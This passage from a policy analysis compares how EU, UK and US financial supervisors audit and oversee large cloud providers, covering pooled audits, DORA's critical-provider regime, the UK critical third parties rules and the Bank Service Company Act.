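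Many banks would rather rely on certificates than audit cloud providers. The German Banking Industry Committee, GBIC (2024), asked the ECB to let regular, neutral certification replace audits of the largest providers, with supervisors confirming the result. Bitkom, a German technology association, argued that independent auditors back the certificates and that DORA lets even the EU's overseers rely on them. But the ECB, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, called it "not sufficient to rely solely on" certificates and the provider's statements in its final guide to cloud outsourcing (ECB, 2025). It said that a bank that does so may lack first-hand knowledge of the provider's premises, systems and subcontractors.

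Several replies in the ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2025) describe replacing audits with certification as good practice. This looks like an editing mistake, because the replies contradict the guide and repeat the German banks' wording almost exactly. The guide creates no new legal duties, but on this point it follows the Delegated Regulation, which binds banks.

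### A hypothetical: forty banks and one provider

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 banks use the same cloud provider and each sends four auditors for two weeks. The audits take 320 auditor-weeks in total, and the provider has to host 80 weeks of visits, so some visits must overlap to fit into a year.

Suppose the banks instead send a single team of 12 for six weeks. This takes 72 auditor-weeks, less than a quarter of what separate audits would take, and the provider hosts six weeks of visits.

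The pooled team may do better than separate teams on topics that concern every bank. If it divides its time equally among eight topics, each gets nine auditor-weeks, which is more than any bank would have spent on its entire separate audit. But a topic ranked ninth gets no time. For example, three of the banks might keep their encryption keys in a special service that the other 37 do not use. Each of the three could have spent all eight of its auditor-weeks on that service if it had audited alone. In the pool, the other banks can outvote them, and at least 28 of the 40 banks have nobody on the team to argue for them.

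Banks can make a joint audit better suited to their individual needs, but doing so gives up some of the savings from sharing it. The ECB considers it good practice for a joint team to include at least one technical expert from each bank. It also suggests that the banks set the inspection plan by consensus and that each follow up separately on issues that concern it alone. The table compares the options.

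| Arrangement | Calculation | Auditor-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Forty separate audits | 40 × 4 × 2 | 320 |
| One team of 12 | 12 × 6 | 72 |
| One expert from every bank for the full six weeks | 40 × 6 | 240 |
| One team of 12, plus follow-up by the three banks with the special service (two auditors each for a week) | 72 + 3 × 2 × 1 | 78 |
| One team of 12, plus a fifth of every bank's original audit | 72 + 40 × 1.6 | 136 |

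Keeping an expert from every bank on the team throughout loses most of the saving in auditor time. The banks could instead keep the total at 72 auditor-weeks by having each of the 40 experts work for nine days, but the experts are unlikely to learn a hyperscaler's systems well in that time. Targeted follow-up takes much less auditor time. Even if every bank repeated a fifth of its original audit, as in Girg and Bahnemann's illustration, the total would be less than half of 320 auditor-weeks.

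Banks with unusual risks can mostly avoid the poorer fit of a joint audit by doing extra work. That work is tempting to skip, because they already have a thick report that other banks and perhaps their supervisors treat as adequate.

### Secrecy between rivals

Pooling also requires competitors to share information. AFME, which represents banks in Europe's wholesale markets, told the ECB that firms may not want others in the pool to know which cloud services they use. It also asked how a team could set a single audit scope for banks that use different services for purposes of different importance. The ECB answered only that the team should agree on the scope beforehand.

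Ireland's banking federation went further and said that joint audits by banks were likely to create unacceptable security risks. The concern is reasonable, because CCAG shares all its detailed plans, evidence and reports within the audit team so that each institution can form its own opinion. Pooling therefore reduces the number of visits to the provider much more than it reduces the number of companies holding sensitive notes about it.

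The Irish federation preferred to have an outside firm audit on behalf of a group of banks. In January 2025 the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists in London, WCIT (2025), announced that it had completed a pooled audit of this kind with the accounting firm Grant Thornton for leading British and global banks. WCIT called it the first pooled audit of cloud providers, although CCAG had run its pilot seven years earlier. An outside firm can keep each bank's details from the others, but the banks learn less about the provider themselves, and there may be few suitable firms. Europe's savings banks pointed out to the ECB that banks could hire the same firm whose review had earned the provider its certificate.

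### Do pooled audits become routine tours?

A more basic objection is that an annual visit may involve little real scrutiny when the timetable and checklist are familiar and the host is friendly. The provider knows months ahead who is coming and what they want to see. It also chooses the experts who answer questions and can prepare them.

AWS's accounts of the audits do little to dispel this suspicion. Before the 2023 audit, AWS held briefing sessions for the auditors in Paris, Barcelona and London. The audit began with a joint kick-off in Berlin, followed by fieldwork by video and at Amazon's offices in Virginia, and ended with a "closure ceremony" in Warsaw. In their report, the auditors thanked AWS for its help. After the 2024 audit, CCAG's coordinators praised AWS's "exceptional collaboration" and "commitment to transparency". Neither account mentions any weaknesses, but a company is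 unlikely to publish those on its blog.

Providers and participants reply that the auditors see real evidence. AWS says the auditors assessed its controls using samples and had access to its specialists. It says the briefings were meant to give them a shared understanding of the cloud, which is plausible, since auditors who do not understand how AWS works would be easy to mislead. Google says its audit teams tested policies, processes and technologies over about six months. One of its audits was fully remote, which would have made it easiest to limit auditors to a superficial look. Christina Hepp, a head of audit at Commerzbank, said in Google's account of that audit that the auditors had "extensive transparency" into Google's processes and live systems, checked documents and samples, and interviewed specialists.

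All of these people have reasons to speak well of the audits. Providers want to sell to banks, and banks want to convince their supervisors that they are in control. Tuffers's complaint about inheriting all the findings is better evidence, because it describes an inconvenience, and a mere tour would not leave a team with problems to follow up. The ECB also says that it has observed joint audits in its supervision and considers them good practice, but it is judging the method, not how deeply any particular team looked.

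Pooled audits therefore probably involve more scrutiny than a guided tour, but outsiders can't tell how much more. They could judge this much better if CCAG published the number of serious findings and how long providers took to fix them. CCAG could publish these figures without describing any particular weakness.

Some measures help keep joint audits from becoming routine. The ECB recommends that banks take turns leading the inspection team to prevent blind spots. The group can also change its topics from year to year, and any member can inspect the provider again on its own.

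FINOS's *Common Cloud Controls* (2026) argues that banks keep rebuilding descriptions of identical controls, which causes delay, cost and fatigue without making anything meaningfully safer. FINOS, a foundation that develops shared software and standards for finance, is promoting its own standard as the remedy, but the criticism also applies to a pooled audit that covers the same list of controls every year.

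Europe's internal auditors mostly favour pooled audits. Their confederation, ECIIA, told the ECB that the proposed practice of having each bank follow up on its own issues matched CCAG's approach and best practice. It also asked how to get providers to support audits properly, which it called a general problem that a single bank's audit department cannot solve. The ECB replied that it had no good practices to offer and referred the auditors to the audit clause that DORA requires in banks' contracts with providers, and to the ESAs' new powers to oversee critical providers directly.

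## What can EU supervisors demand from cloud providers directly?

Before DORA, a European financial supervisor that wanted to inspect a cloud provider generally had to go through a bank, whose contract might give the supervisor access. The EU has dozens of financial supervisors, and each would have had to organise its own inspections. Recital 88 of DORA, which accompanies the European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022), argues that separate inspections would burden providers and still leave supervisors without a complete picture. Articles 31 to 44 therefore place the most important technology suppliers under direct oversight by the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs).

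The ESAs' powers are strong for obtaining information and much weaker for making a provider change anything.

### Getting onto the list

Oversight starts with financial firms' registers of technology contracts, which national supervisors collect and pass to the ESAs every year. The ESAs then assess suppliers on four criteria from Article 31:

- how badly financial services would suffer if the supplier had a large-scale failure, given the number of its financial customers and their total assets,
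- how important those customers are, including how many of them are systemically important institutions,
- how far financial firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, and
- how hard the supplier would be to replace.

The ESAs can also take into account banks' indirect reliance on a cloud provider. For example, if 200 banks buy fraud-detection software from ten small companies that all run it on the same cloud, the banks depend on that cloud provider even though they have no contract with it for the software.

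Article 31 left the European Commission to specify the criteria further, and the Commission's rules divide them into eleven tests. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' oversight guide, *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), the authorities first apply six quantitative tests to the register data and then five qualitative ones to the results. All eleven measure how much the financial sector depends on the provider. Neither poor security nor valuable material stored by a customer outside finance makes a provider critical.

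Some suppliers are exempt, including financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms, companies that serve only their own group, and suppliers whose business with financial firms stays within one member state. The ESAs also leave out systems that central banks already oversee, such as the bank messaging network SWIFT.

A supplier that the ESAs consider critical has six weeks to respond with a reasoned statement. If the ESAs then designate it as critical, oversight must begin within a month of the final notice, and the supplier must tell its financial customers. A supplier that has not been designated can apply for designation for a fixed fee and gets a decision within six months.

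A critical provider based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms must stop using it. The hyperscalers already had European subsidiaries.

### The first nineteen

The ESAs designated 19 companies as critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025. EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes their services as ranging from core infrastructure to business and data services. The journalist Elizabeth Howcroft reported that the list included the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange, Tata Consultancy Services and the London Stock Exchange Group. Google Cloud and the London Stock Exchange Group welcomed their designation, and AWS said it had been preparing for it.

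The ESAs must update the list every year. On 3 December 2026, Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) still gave the November 2025 list of 19 companies as current. Anthropic and OpenAI were not on it.

### Who does the overseeing

Each critical provider's Lead Overseer is whichever of the three ESAs covers the financial customers with the largest combined assets. Suppose the banks that use a provider have combined assets of €20 trillion, the insurers and pension funds €6 trillion, and the firms in ESMA's sector €3 trillion. The EBA would be the Lead Overseer, even if the insurers were more numerous or relied more heavily on the provider.

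The ESAs have put their oversight staff into a single joint directorate, which has been running since October 2024, so a provider deals with much the same organisation whichever authority formally oversees it.

A joint examination team for each provider does most of the work. Its members come from the ESAs and from the authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers. Authorities that supervise the provider under the EU's general cybersecurity law, and one national authority from the country where the provider is established, can also volunteer staff. DORA requires team members to have expertise in technology and operational risk. A team can examine a hyperscaler's virtualisation layer only if the authorities send people who understand it, and those people can probably earn more at a hyperscaler.

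Every year the ESAs assess the risks that each provider poses and draw up a plan of examinations. The provider sees a draft and has 15 days to explain how the plan would affect its customers outside finance. The assessment includes the physical security of data centres, the confidentiality of data, incident handling, security testing and the provider's own audits.

Several of these subjects matter to an AI developer on the same cloud. But the ESAs state in their guide that oversight does not cover issues with services to customers outside DORA. A team could examine a virtualisation layer that banks and an AI developer share, because the banks depend on it. The team would have much less reason to visit a building full of AI chips that no bank uses.

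The Lead Overseer charges the providers fees that cover the full cost of its oversight, in proportion to their turnover. DORA requires the European Commission to write the rules for these fees.

### Requests, investigations and inspections

Much of the routine oversight is desk-based. The examination team meets the provider's managers and staff and collects regular reports, such as organisation charts, technology budgets and security test results. It can use these to decide what to examine more closely.

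If something unexpected happens, such as a break-in, the Lead Overseer can ask for information in two ways. Answering a "simple request" is voluntary, and the Lead Overseer must tell the provider so, but any answer must not be incorrect or misleading. A formal decision is compulsory and can cover contracts, internal policies, security audit reports, incident reports and information about subcontractors. The provider can appeal the decision to the ESAs' Board of Appeal and ask the EU's Court of Justice to review it.

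A general investigation goes deeper. It may cover one provider or compare several on the same subject, such as how they control administrators' access. The investigators can:

- examine records, data and procedures in any form,
- take certified copies or extracts,
- summon the provider's representatives to explain facts or documents,
- interview anyone else who agrees to it, and
- request records of telephone and data traffic.

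EU supervisors' investigative powers go further than a bank's audit right. Their investigators may copy any material relevant to the investigation, including staff access lists that a provider might not let a bank's auditor copy.

Inspections are the most intrusive step. The European Union's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022) allows inspectors to enter any of a provider's business premises and to seal rooms, books or records for as long as the inspection requires. Inspections must cover the full range of relevant systems, networks, devices and data that contribute to services for financial firms. The Lead Overseer normally gives reasonable notice, but may give none in an emergency or if notice would make the inspection ineffective.

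If inspectors arrived without notice, the provider would not have the time to prepare that it gets before a pooled audit. Inspectors could check whether an engineer's access matches the list the provider supplied the week before. It is unclear how often the ESAs will do this. Their guide describes inspections as resource-intensive and sets out a long sequence of planning, information gathering and scoping before a site visit.

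After the visit, the team writes a report of facts and preliminary findings, which the provider checks. The two sides discuss the important findings at a closing meeting. The Lead Overseer has three months from the end of the inspection to adopt recommendations.

### Which refusals cost money

Under Article 35, supervisors can request information, investigate and inspect providers, request reports on what providers have done about recommendations, and issue those recommendations. Periodic penalties apply only to the first three powers, so a provider that ignores a recommendation cannot be fined for it under Article 35.

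| What the authorities want | Is the provider obliged? | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a simple request | No | A compulsory decision |
| Information required by decision | Yes | Daily penalty |
| Cooperation with an investigation | Yes | Daily penalty |
| Entry to premises in the EU | Yes | Daily penalty; authorities may require banks to end their contracts |
| Entry to premises outside the EU | No, the provider must consent | The authorities rely on the evidence they have |
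| A report on follow-up to recommendations | Yes | Daily penalty |
| A reply to a recommendation within 60 days | Yes | Public notice |
| Action on the recommendation | No | Public notice if the explanation is inadequate; authorities may restrict banks' use of the service |

A provider that has done nothing about a recommendation may have to say so in a follow-up report. It risks a daily penalty if it withholds the report, but not if it files the report and leaves the weakness in place.

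Before any penalty, the provider has at least 30 days to comply and a chance to comment on the findings. If it still refuses, the Lead Overseer must impose a penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months.

For a provider with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, the calculation is:

- average daily turnover: €100 billion ÷ 365 = about €274 million
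- maximum penalty per day: 1% of €274 million = about €2.7 million
- maximum over six months: €2.74 million × 182 days = about €500 million

The total comes to half a percent of annual turnover. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4%, or €4 billion for the same company. A €500 million penalty is more than enough to discourage a provider from withholding routine documents, but it might not be enough if the documents contain something that could drive away many of its customers. Article 35 does not specify whether the Lead Overseer could start a second six-month penalty for the same refusal.

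### What happens when a provider rejects a recommendation

The ESAs can recommend almost anything that affects the risks a provider poses to financial firms. Article 35 mentions patches, updates, encryption, contract terms and subcontracting. The Lead Overseer can recommend that a provider not hire a particular subcontractor outside the EU if the work supports critical functions and the risk to finance is clear and serious. The guide describes all these recommendations as non-binding.

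Suppose a joint examination team finds, during an inspection that ends on 1 March, that the forty engineers in the earlier example have permanent access to the machines that run a key-management service. The ESAs draft a recommendation to replace permanent access with temporary approvals. The provider has 30 days to describe how this would affect its customers outside finance and to suggest ways of reducing the harm.

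The Lead Overseer must adopt the recommendation by 1 June. If it does so that day, the provider has until 31 July to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. The guide gives three to six months as an example for short-term fixes, and up to one or two years for complex ones. If the provider agrees and has six months from 1 June, the engineers could keep their permanent access until December, nine months after the inspectors left. That is quick for financial regulation, but an attacker with one engineer's password could act much sooner.

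If the provider refuses, the Lead Overseer judges its explanation. If the explanation is inadequate or the provider does not reply, the Lead Overseer must publish the provider's name and the nature of the problem. It can withhold the notice if publication would cause disproportionate damage or seriously endanger the financial markets. A notice about an unrepaired security weakness might well qualify for this exception, since attackers could use it.

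A provider is free to reject a recommendation, so the authorities' leverage is mainly over its customers. National supervisors tell the affected banks about the risks that prompted the recommendation, and the banks are legally required to take those risks into account. A bank could respond by moving its encryption keys elsewhere or by using its right to terminate the contract.

If a bank does too little, its supervisor can warn it that a decision may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, the supervisor can order the bank to suspend its use of the service, partly or completely, until the risk is resolved. If necessary, it can order the bank to end the contract. The supervisor has to consider how serious and long-lasting the problem is, whether the provider acted deliberately, and whether leaving would endanger the bank's own operations. It must also give the bank enough time to carry out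 its exit plan.

Supervisors probably won't suspend the use of a hyperscaler across the banking system, because that could cause the kind of outage DORA is meant to prevent. The provider knows this, so a partial suspension is a more credible threat. For example, a supervisor could forbid banks to put new systems on the affected key-management service but let their existing payment systems keep running. The provider would then lose sales without any interruption to the banks' services.

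Each supervisor also decides separately for its own banks, so one might order a suspension while another only sends a warning. If a provider's refusal threatens a large part of the financial sector and individual warnings have not produced a consistent response, the Lead Overseer may send the supervisors a non-binding, non-public opinion.

### Inspections outside the EU

American cloud companies do much of their engineering in the United States, including work on the management systems and virtualisation software that their European data centres use. Under Article 36, the Lead Overseer may inspect premises outside the EU only if it cannot achieve its aims through the provider's EU subsidiary or premises. Four further conditions apply:

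- The Lead Overseer considers the inspection necessary.
- The inspection relates directly to services for financial firms in the EU.
- The provider consents.
- The foreign country's relevant authority has received official notice and does not object.

So either the provider or a foreign government can stop the visit. Inspectors abroad also have fewer powers. They can enter premises, examine and copy records and interview people who agree to talk, but they cannot seal a room, summon the provider's representatives or request telephone and data traffic records. If the visit does not happen, the Lead Overseer must work from the facts and documents it has, record what it could not establish, and take those gaps into account in its recommendations.

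Banks have sometimes gained access more easily, as they did in Virginia for the 2023 pooled audit of AWS. A provider that signs a bank's audit clause agrees to audits in advance, whereas Article 36 lets it decide whether to consent when the inspectors ask. The banks' own supervisors also have contractual access rights, which Article 30 does not limit to the EU. But once the Lead Overseer has adopted its annual plan for a provider, national supervisors need its agreement to take measures concerning that provider.

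EU supervisors can obtain documents from outside the EU more easily than they can carry out inspections there. The ESAs expect a critical provider's EU subsidiary to have the authority and technical capacity to obtain information from the rest of the group and to make the relevant staff available. The EU also requires a subsidiary so that it can enforce penalties against a company on its own territory (Recital 81).

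The 2025 list raised doubts about how far this arrangement reaches. In their guide, published four months earlier, the ESAs explained that they designate the parent company "where applicable" and can oversee the subsidiaries that serve financial firms. But according to ICTTF's *DORA*, a post in an online community for technology-risk professionals, the list names the parent companies of Accenture and Bloomberg but the European businesses of Amazon (Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl), Google Cloud and the data-centre company Equinix.

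*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers "could still be limited" even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. This worry is reasonable because a European subsidiary signs contracts and may run data centres, but its American parent can decide who has access to the underlying software. If the parent withholds a document, the ESAs can penalise the subsidiary for not supplying it, but a penalty does not guarantee that they will get the document.

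The size of the penalty may also depend on which company the ESAs named. Article 35 refers to the critical provider's worldwide turnover and does not mention its group, so a court might have to decide whether the group's turnover counts. If only a subsidiary's turnover of €20 billion counts, the maximum falls to about €550,000 a day, or €100 million over six months. The ESAs could argue that "provider" means the whole group, since DORA requires them to consider a group's services together when they assess whether a supplier is critical.

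On the other hand, naming the subsidiary has practical advantages. The subsidiary usually deals with European customers, and it has offices that inspectors can enter without anyone's consent and assets within reach of European courts. Inspectors would still need consent to inspect premises in the United States if the parent were designated, because Article 36 applies whenever the premises are outside the EU.

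Financial firms and suppliers have had little official help with such questions. In March 2025, someone asked the authorities whether audits and inspections would work the same way for a provider outside Europe. ESMA's *Clarification on DORA Audits for Non-European ICT Service Providers* (2025) lists the question as rejected.

### What the overseers have done so far

The joint directorate spent its first year preparing. The ESAs published their guide in July 2025, collected the registers, assessed the suppliers and announced the 19 designations in November. In January 2026 they signed an agreement with the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority to cooperate on critical providers, according to Business Quarter. This could make visits to British premises easier to arrange, since Article 36 also applies to the United Kingdom now that it is outside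 the EU.

Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) summarises a discussion at a forum for financial companies and regulators. An unnamed speaker from a major cloud provider said that designation had brought the company under direct and continuous oversight by the ESAs for the first time, but that the company had prepared for several years and the change had been "more evolutionary than revolutionary". This may mean that its security was already good, or that the overseers had not yet asked for anything difficult.

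The ESAs marked two years of DORA oversight with a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026. The European Banking Authority's *The first two years of DORA Oversight* presents the conference as part of Europe's response to rising cyber threats. The two years include preparation, and the first critical providers had been on the list for barely a year. Business Quarter reported that officials expected AI developers to qualify for designation eventually but announced no new names. Its account of the conference includes no inspection count, findings or penalties.

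Most of that information is confidential. The ESAs do not publish their recommendations, and they share inspection reports with the provider so that it can check them. They must send a yearly oversight report to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, but Article 32 does not require them to publish it. The public learns of a daily penalty or a rejected recommendation only if the Lead Overseer decides that disclosure would not do too much damage. A provider that accepts all its recommendations need never appear in a public notice, even if they were numerous and serious.

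Bank supervisors receive the recommendations and must tell banks about the risks, but they do not have to share the recommendations. An AI developer using the same machines has no right to the recommendations or the warnings, so it could continue to rely on a key-management service after all the banks using those machines had been warned about it.

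## How do the UK and US supervise cloud providers that serve banks?

Unlike the EU's overseers, British regulators can order a cloud provider to repair a weakness, but they cannot fine it for refusing. The EU's overseers can penalise a provider for withholding documents. American bank regulators have had some power over banks' suppliers since 1962 and can use it without first putting a company on a list.

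### How a company comes under British oversight

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, began monitoring the risk from cloud providers in 2018. By 2021 it had concluded that relying on a few providers could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). Parliament then passed the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which added a chapter on "critical third parties" (CTPs) to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. The regulators' detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025.

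The Treasury may designate a supplier as a CTP only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. As in the EU, a supplier with poor security can remain undesignated because few banks use it.

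Before designating a supplier, the Treasury usually waits for a recommendation from the three regulators that would oversee it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Bank's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The Treasury expects each case to take about six months, including about three months for the company to respond. Parliament does not debate or vote on the designation. Unlike in the EU, a supplier cannot apply to be designated. A foreign supplier needs only a UK address for legal documents, not a British subsidiary.

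For more than 18 months the rules applied to nobody. The Treasury then designated four companies from 13 July 2026, as it announced in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

The Treasury had found that two-thirds of British firms rely on these four cloud providers, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026).

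On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties. These companies supply financial firms with investment software, data and payment technology. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported that this brought the total to nine and that the government expects the number to stay small. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the nine.

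The Treasury told Parliament in a letter, quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), that designating a provider implies no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of its services. The rules also forbid a provider from advertising its designation as an endorsement.

### What a designated provider must do

Most of the rules cover only "systemic third party services", meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. A large cloud provider may sell hundreds of products to banks, and only some will qualify. The regulators also consider anything that could reasonably affect the resilience of a systemic service to be in scope, so they could ask about a shared management system that banks never buy as a product. A cluster of AI chips that no financial firm depends on would probably be out of scope.

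Six Fundamental Rules set the general standard. A provider must:

1. conduct its business with integrity,
2. use due skill, care and diligence,
3. act prudently,
4. have effective risk strategies and risk management systems,
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively, and
6. be open and cooperative with the regulators, and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know.

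The sixth rule covers everything the provider sells to financial firms, and the other five cover only systemic services.

Eight more specific requirements cover governance, risk management, the supply chain, technology and cyber resilience, changes to systems, mapping, incidents and the end of a contract. Mapping means identifying the people, systems and suppliers that a service needs to run. A provider must include essential systems that are hidden from view, such as the one that translates internet names into addresses, because their failure can bring down everything that depends on them.

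The requirement on technology and cyber resilience matters most for security. The draft said that providers "must" ensure the resilience of the relevant technology, but the regulators changed this to "reasonable steps" at the request of two respondents, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the policy statement that introduced the final rules. The regulators refused one respondent's request to replace all eight requirements with a statement that the provider's practices were consistent with ISO 27001 and a related standard, because a certificate may confirm that a control exists without showing that it works.

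A provider must also set an "appropriate maximum tolerable level of disruption" for each systemic service. It chooses its own measures, at least one of which must involve time. For example, it might decide that a storage service can be down for at most four hours. That limit helps a bank that has to keep card payments running, but a thief who copies files without interrupting the service would not breach it.

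### Tests, self-assessments and incident reports

A provider must test at least once a year whether it could keep each systemic service within its limit during a "severe but plausible" disruption. The scenarios should regularly include the failure of an important subcontractor, a loss of power, and damage to data by ransomware or a malicious insider. The regulators can also ask for other scenarios.

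Under the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS6/24, *Operational resilience* (2024), the provider should assume in these tests that the disruption has already happened and concentrate on recovery. A separate requirement on risk management covers prevention. The focus on recovery makes sense for a payment system, which can restart after an attack, but an AI developer has no equivalent way to recover once somebody has copied its model weights.

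The provider must also rehearse its incident plan, or "playbook", with a representative sample of its financial customers. The first rehearsal is due within a year of designation, and later ones at least every two years. Some respondents wanted to make customers' attendance compulsory, since a rehearsal with few banks would reveal little about a crisis that affects all of them, but the regulators have left it voluntary for now.

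The regulators get much of their routine information from self-assessments, in which each provider explains how it meets each requirement, what it has tested and what it has learned. Providers submit an interim self-assessment within three months of designation (by 13 October 2026 for the first four companies), then a full one every year.

The weakness is that the provider writes the document itself. One respondent recommended regular reviews by independent parties. The regulators decided against routine outside assurance, but they can order a "skilled person" review, in which an outside expert examines a subject and reports to them. How well British oversight works will depend a good deal on how often they do this, because a provider is unlikely to volunteer problems such as engineers having more access than they need.

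The UK rules also do not specifically require the provider to volunteer unrepaired security flaws. The draft rules used the word "vulnerability" loosely, and four respondents worried that they might have to disclose weaknesses that attackers could exploit if the information leaked. The regulators then removed every requirement to disclose such flaws to them or to customers. They can still demand the information, and the sixth Fundamental Rule might require a provider to disclose a flaw that threatened a systemic service, but the regulators will often have to know what to ask for.

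Incident reporting is stricter. An incident counts if it seriously disrupts a systemic service, or if it affects the provider's operations so that the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability of financial firms' assets "is or may be" seriously harmed. The words "may be" matter because a provider often knows that an intruder got in before it knows what the intruder took.

The provider reports to both the regulators and the affected firms. It must send an initial report as soon as practicable, with no fixed deadline in hours, and further reports when the situation changes significantly. The regulators expect a final report within 30 working days of the incident's end. The definition of an incident would not cover the theft of an AI developer's weights if the intruder affected nothing that belonged to a financial firm or supported a systemic service.

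### What a bank gets from the regime

Financial firms that use a provider's systemic services should receive:

- the annual self-assessment, with confidential or sensitive passages redacted by the provider,
- the maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service they use,
- the initial, intermediate and final reports on incidents that affect them,
- details of the scenarios that the provider proposes to test, and an opportunity to join its playbook exercises, and
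- enough timely information to manage the risks of using the service.

That last item can include the provider's own summary of important findings from a skilled person review, with its plans to fix them.

Customers receive the annual self-assessment. The regulators' draft would have given them only a summary, which four respondents said could be too vague. Banks do not receive the interim self-assessment or the playbook, and customers of the first four providers are unlikely to see an annual self-assessment before 2027.

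None of this gives a bank a new right to audit the provider. SS6/24 leaves banks' outsourcing duties unchanged, so a bank that wants to inspect a cloud provider still relies on its contract, as the PRA expects in its earlier statement, SS2/21. Eight respondents asked for a Fundamental Rule requiring providers to be open with customers. The regulators answered that the duties to share information were sufficient, though they told providers to adopt "transparency by default". People who lose money because a provider breaches the regulators' rules also cannot use the Act's usual provision for claiming damages.

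A bank can still use the new material to improve its own audit. If the self-assessment describes a test of administrators' access, the bank can ask under its contract to see the evidence. Even if the provider has blacked out that passage, the bank can tell which area to examine in its audit.

### Orders without fines

British regulators can direct a CTP to do something or stop doing it, if they consider this necessary or expedient for their objectives.

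In the earlier example, forty engineers had permanent access to a key-management service. Under the EU's timetable, they might keep that access for nine months after the inspection even if the provider agreed to change it. A British regulator could direct the provider to replace permanent access with temporary approvals by a set date. It would first have to consult the other two regulators, then give the provider written reasons and a chance to respond. The provider could also refer the matter to a tribunal. If the regulator reasonably considered it necessary, the direction could take effect immediately and the provider could contest it afterwards.

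To find such a problem, the regulators can demand documents from the provider and from other companies in its group. They can therefore send a request to an American parent as well as to the European subsidiary that the Treasury named, though making the parent comply may be harder. If they suspect a breach of the rules, they can appoint investigators, and with a warrant they can enter premises. The chapter on critical third parties does not give them a general power to decide for themselves to carry out an inspection, as EU overseers can, and a British warrant would not authorise entry to a data centre in Virginia.

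**Fines are not among the sanctions.** Two respondents raised concerns about this, and the regulators replied that the Act gives them no power to impose a financial penalty on a CTP. They can do two things to a provider that breaks the rules or ignores a direction. They can publish a statement that it has done so, or they can restrict its business with the financial sector. A restriction can:

- stop the provider from taking on new financial customers or continuing to serve existing ones,
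- stop financial firms from using its services, or
- attach conditions to particular services.

A complete ban would cost a hyperscaler far more than most fines. But the regulators may impose a restriction only if they are satisfied that it would not threaten financial stability or confidence. The Treasury designates a provider because losing its services could do that, so a complete ban is hardest to impose on the companies the regime was written for. A narrower restriction is more plausible, as it is in the EU.

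The regulators' inability to fine therefore matters, because a provider might accept a public reprimand rather than pay to rebuild its access controls, especially if it doubts that the regulators will go further. But a company that sells security to banks would want to avoid a published statement that it had defied the Bank of England. The four cloud companies have held their status for less than five months, so it is too early to judge how they will respond to an order they dislike.

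### Who will pay for British oversight?

In the EU, critical providers pay for their own oversight in proportion to their turnover. The UK began overseeing its first four providers before deciding how to recover the cost. On 24 November 2026 the three regulators asked for views on this, with replies due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). They published their ideas in a chapter of an FCA consultation on fees, CP26/41.

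The consultation covers the principles of charging, the "tariff base" (the measure of size used to divide the bill), the fee model and the method of calculation. The regulators also requested figures on income from systemic services from designated companies and others that might be designated next. This suggests they are considering a charge linked to that income, much as they already fund themselves from fees on the financial firms they regulate. Banks may end up paying part of it. Nine respondents to the earlier consultation on the rules expected providers to pass their compliance costs on to customers.

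The regulators estimated that the regime would bring net benefits of £5 million to £62 million a year. By comparison, they said one failure at the British bank TSB in 2018 cost £387.5 million. These figures measure disruption to banking and do not include the value of protecting a non-financial customer's secrets.

### The American law

When it was passed in 1962, the Bank Service Company Act covered companies that several banks owned together to process their cheques and accounts. It now also covers independent suppliers. When a bank hires a supplier for a service the Act covers, the bank's federal regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

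Three agencies hold this power: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They coordinate their examinations of the largest suppliers. They can examine a supplier without a minister designating it first, even if it isn't important to the whole financial system. In principle, a regulator could examine a company that processes accounts for a single small-town bank.

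The main legal uncertainty is which services the Act covers. It lists tasks such as sorting cheques, calculating interest and preparing statements, and then adds other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical "or similar functions". The agencies read this as including data processing and cloud computing. A company that runs a bank's ledger is clearly covered, but one that rents out bare servers, on which the bank runs its own ledger, could argue that it does no bookkeeping. That argument has had little practical effect, perhaps because it would be awkward for a large cloud provider that wants more business from banks to make it.

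Under the Act, an examiner may look at how the provider performs work for banks, including the shared staff and systems behind it. The Act does not make the examiner responsible for the provider's other customers.

After an examination, the US agencies send their report to the provider. Banks that were already customers can get the open part from their regulator, while another part remains confidential to the agencies. Customers may not pass the report on, and a bank still choosing a provider cannot get it. Even with these limits, American banks can read what government examiners found, while British banks mostly read what the provider has written about itself.

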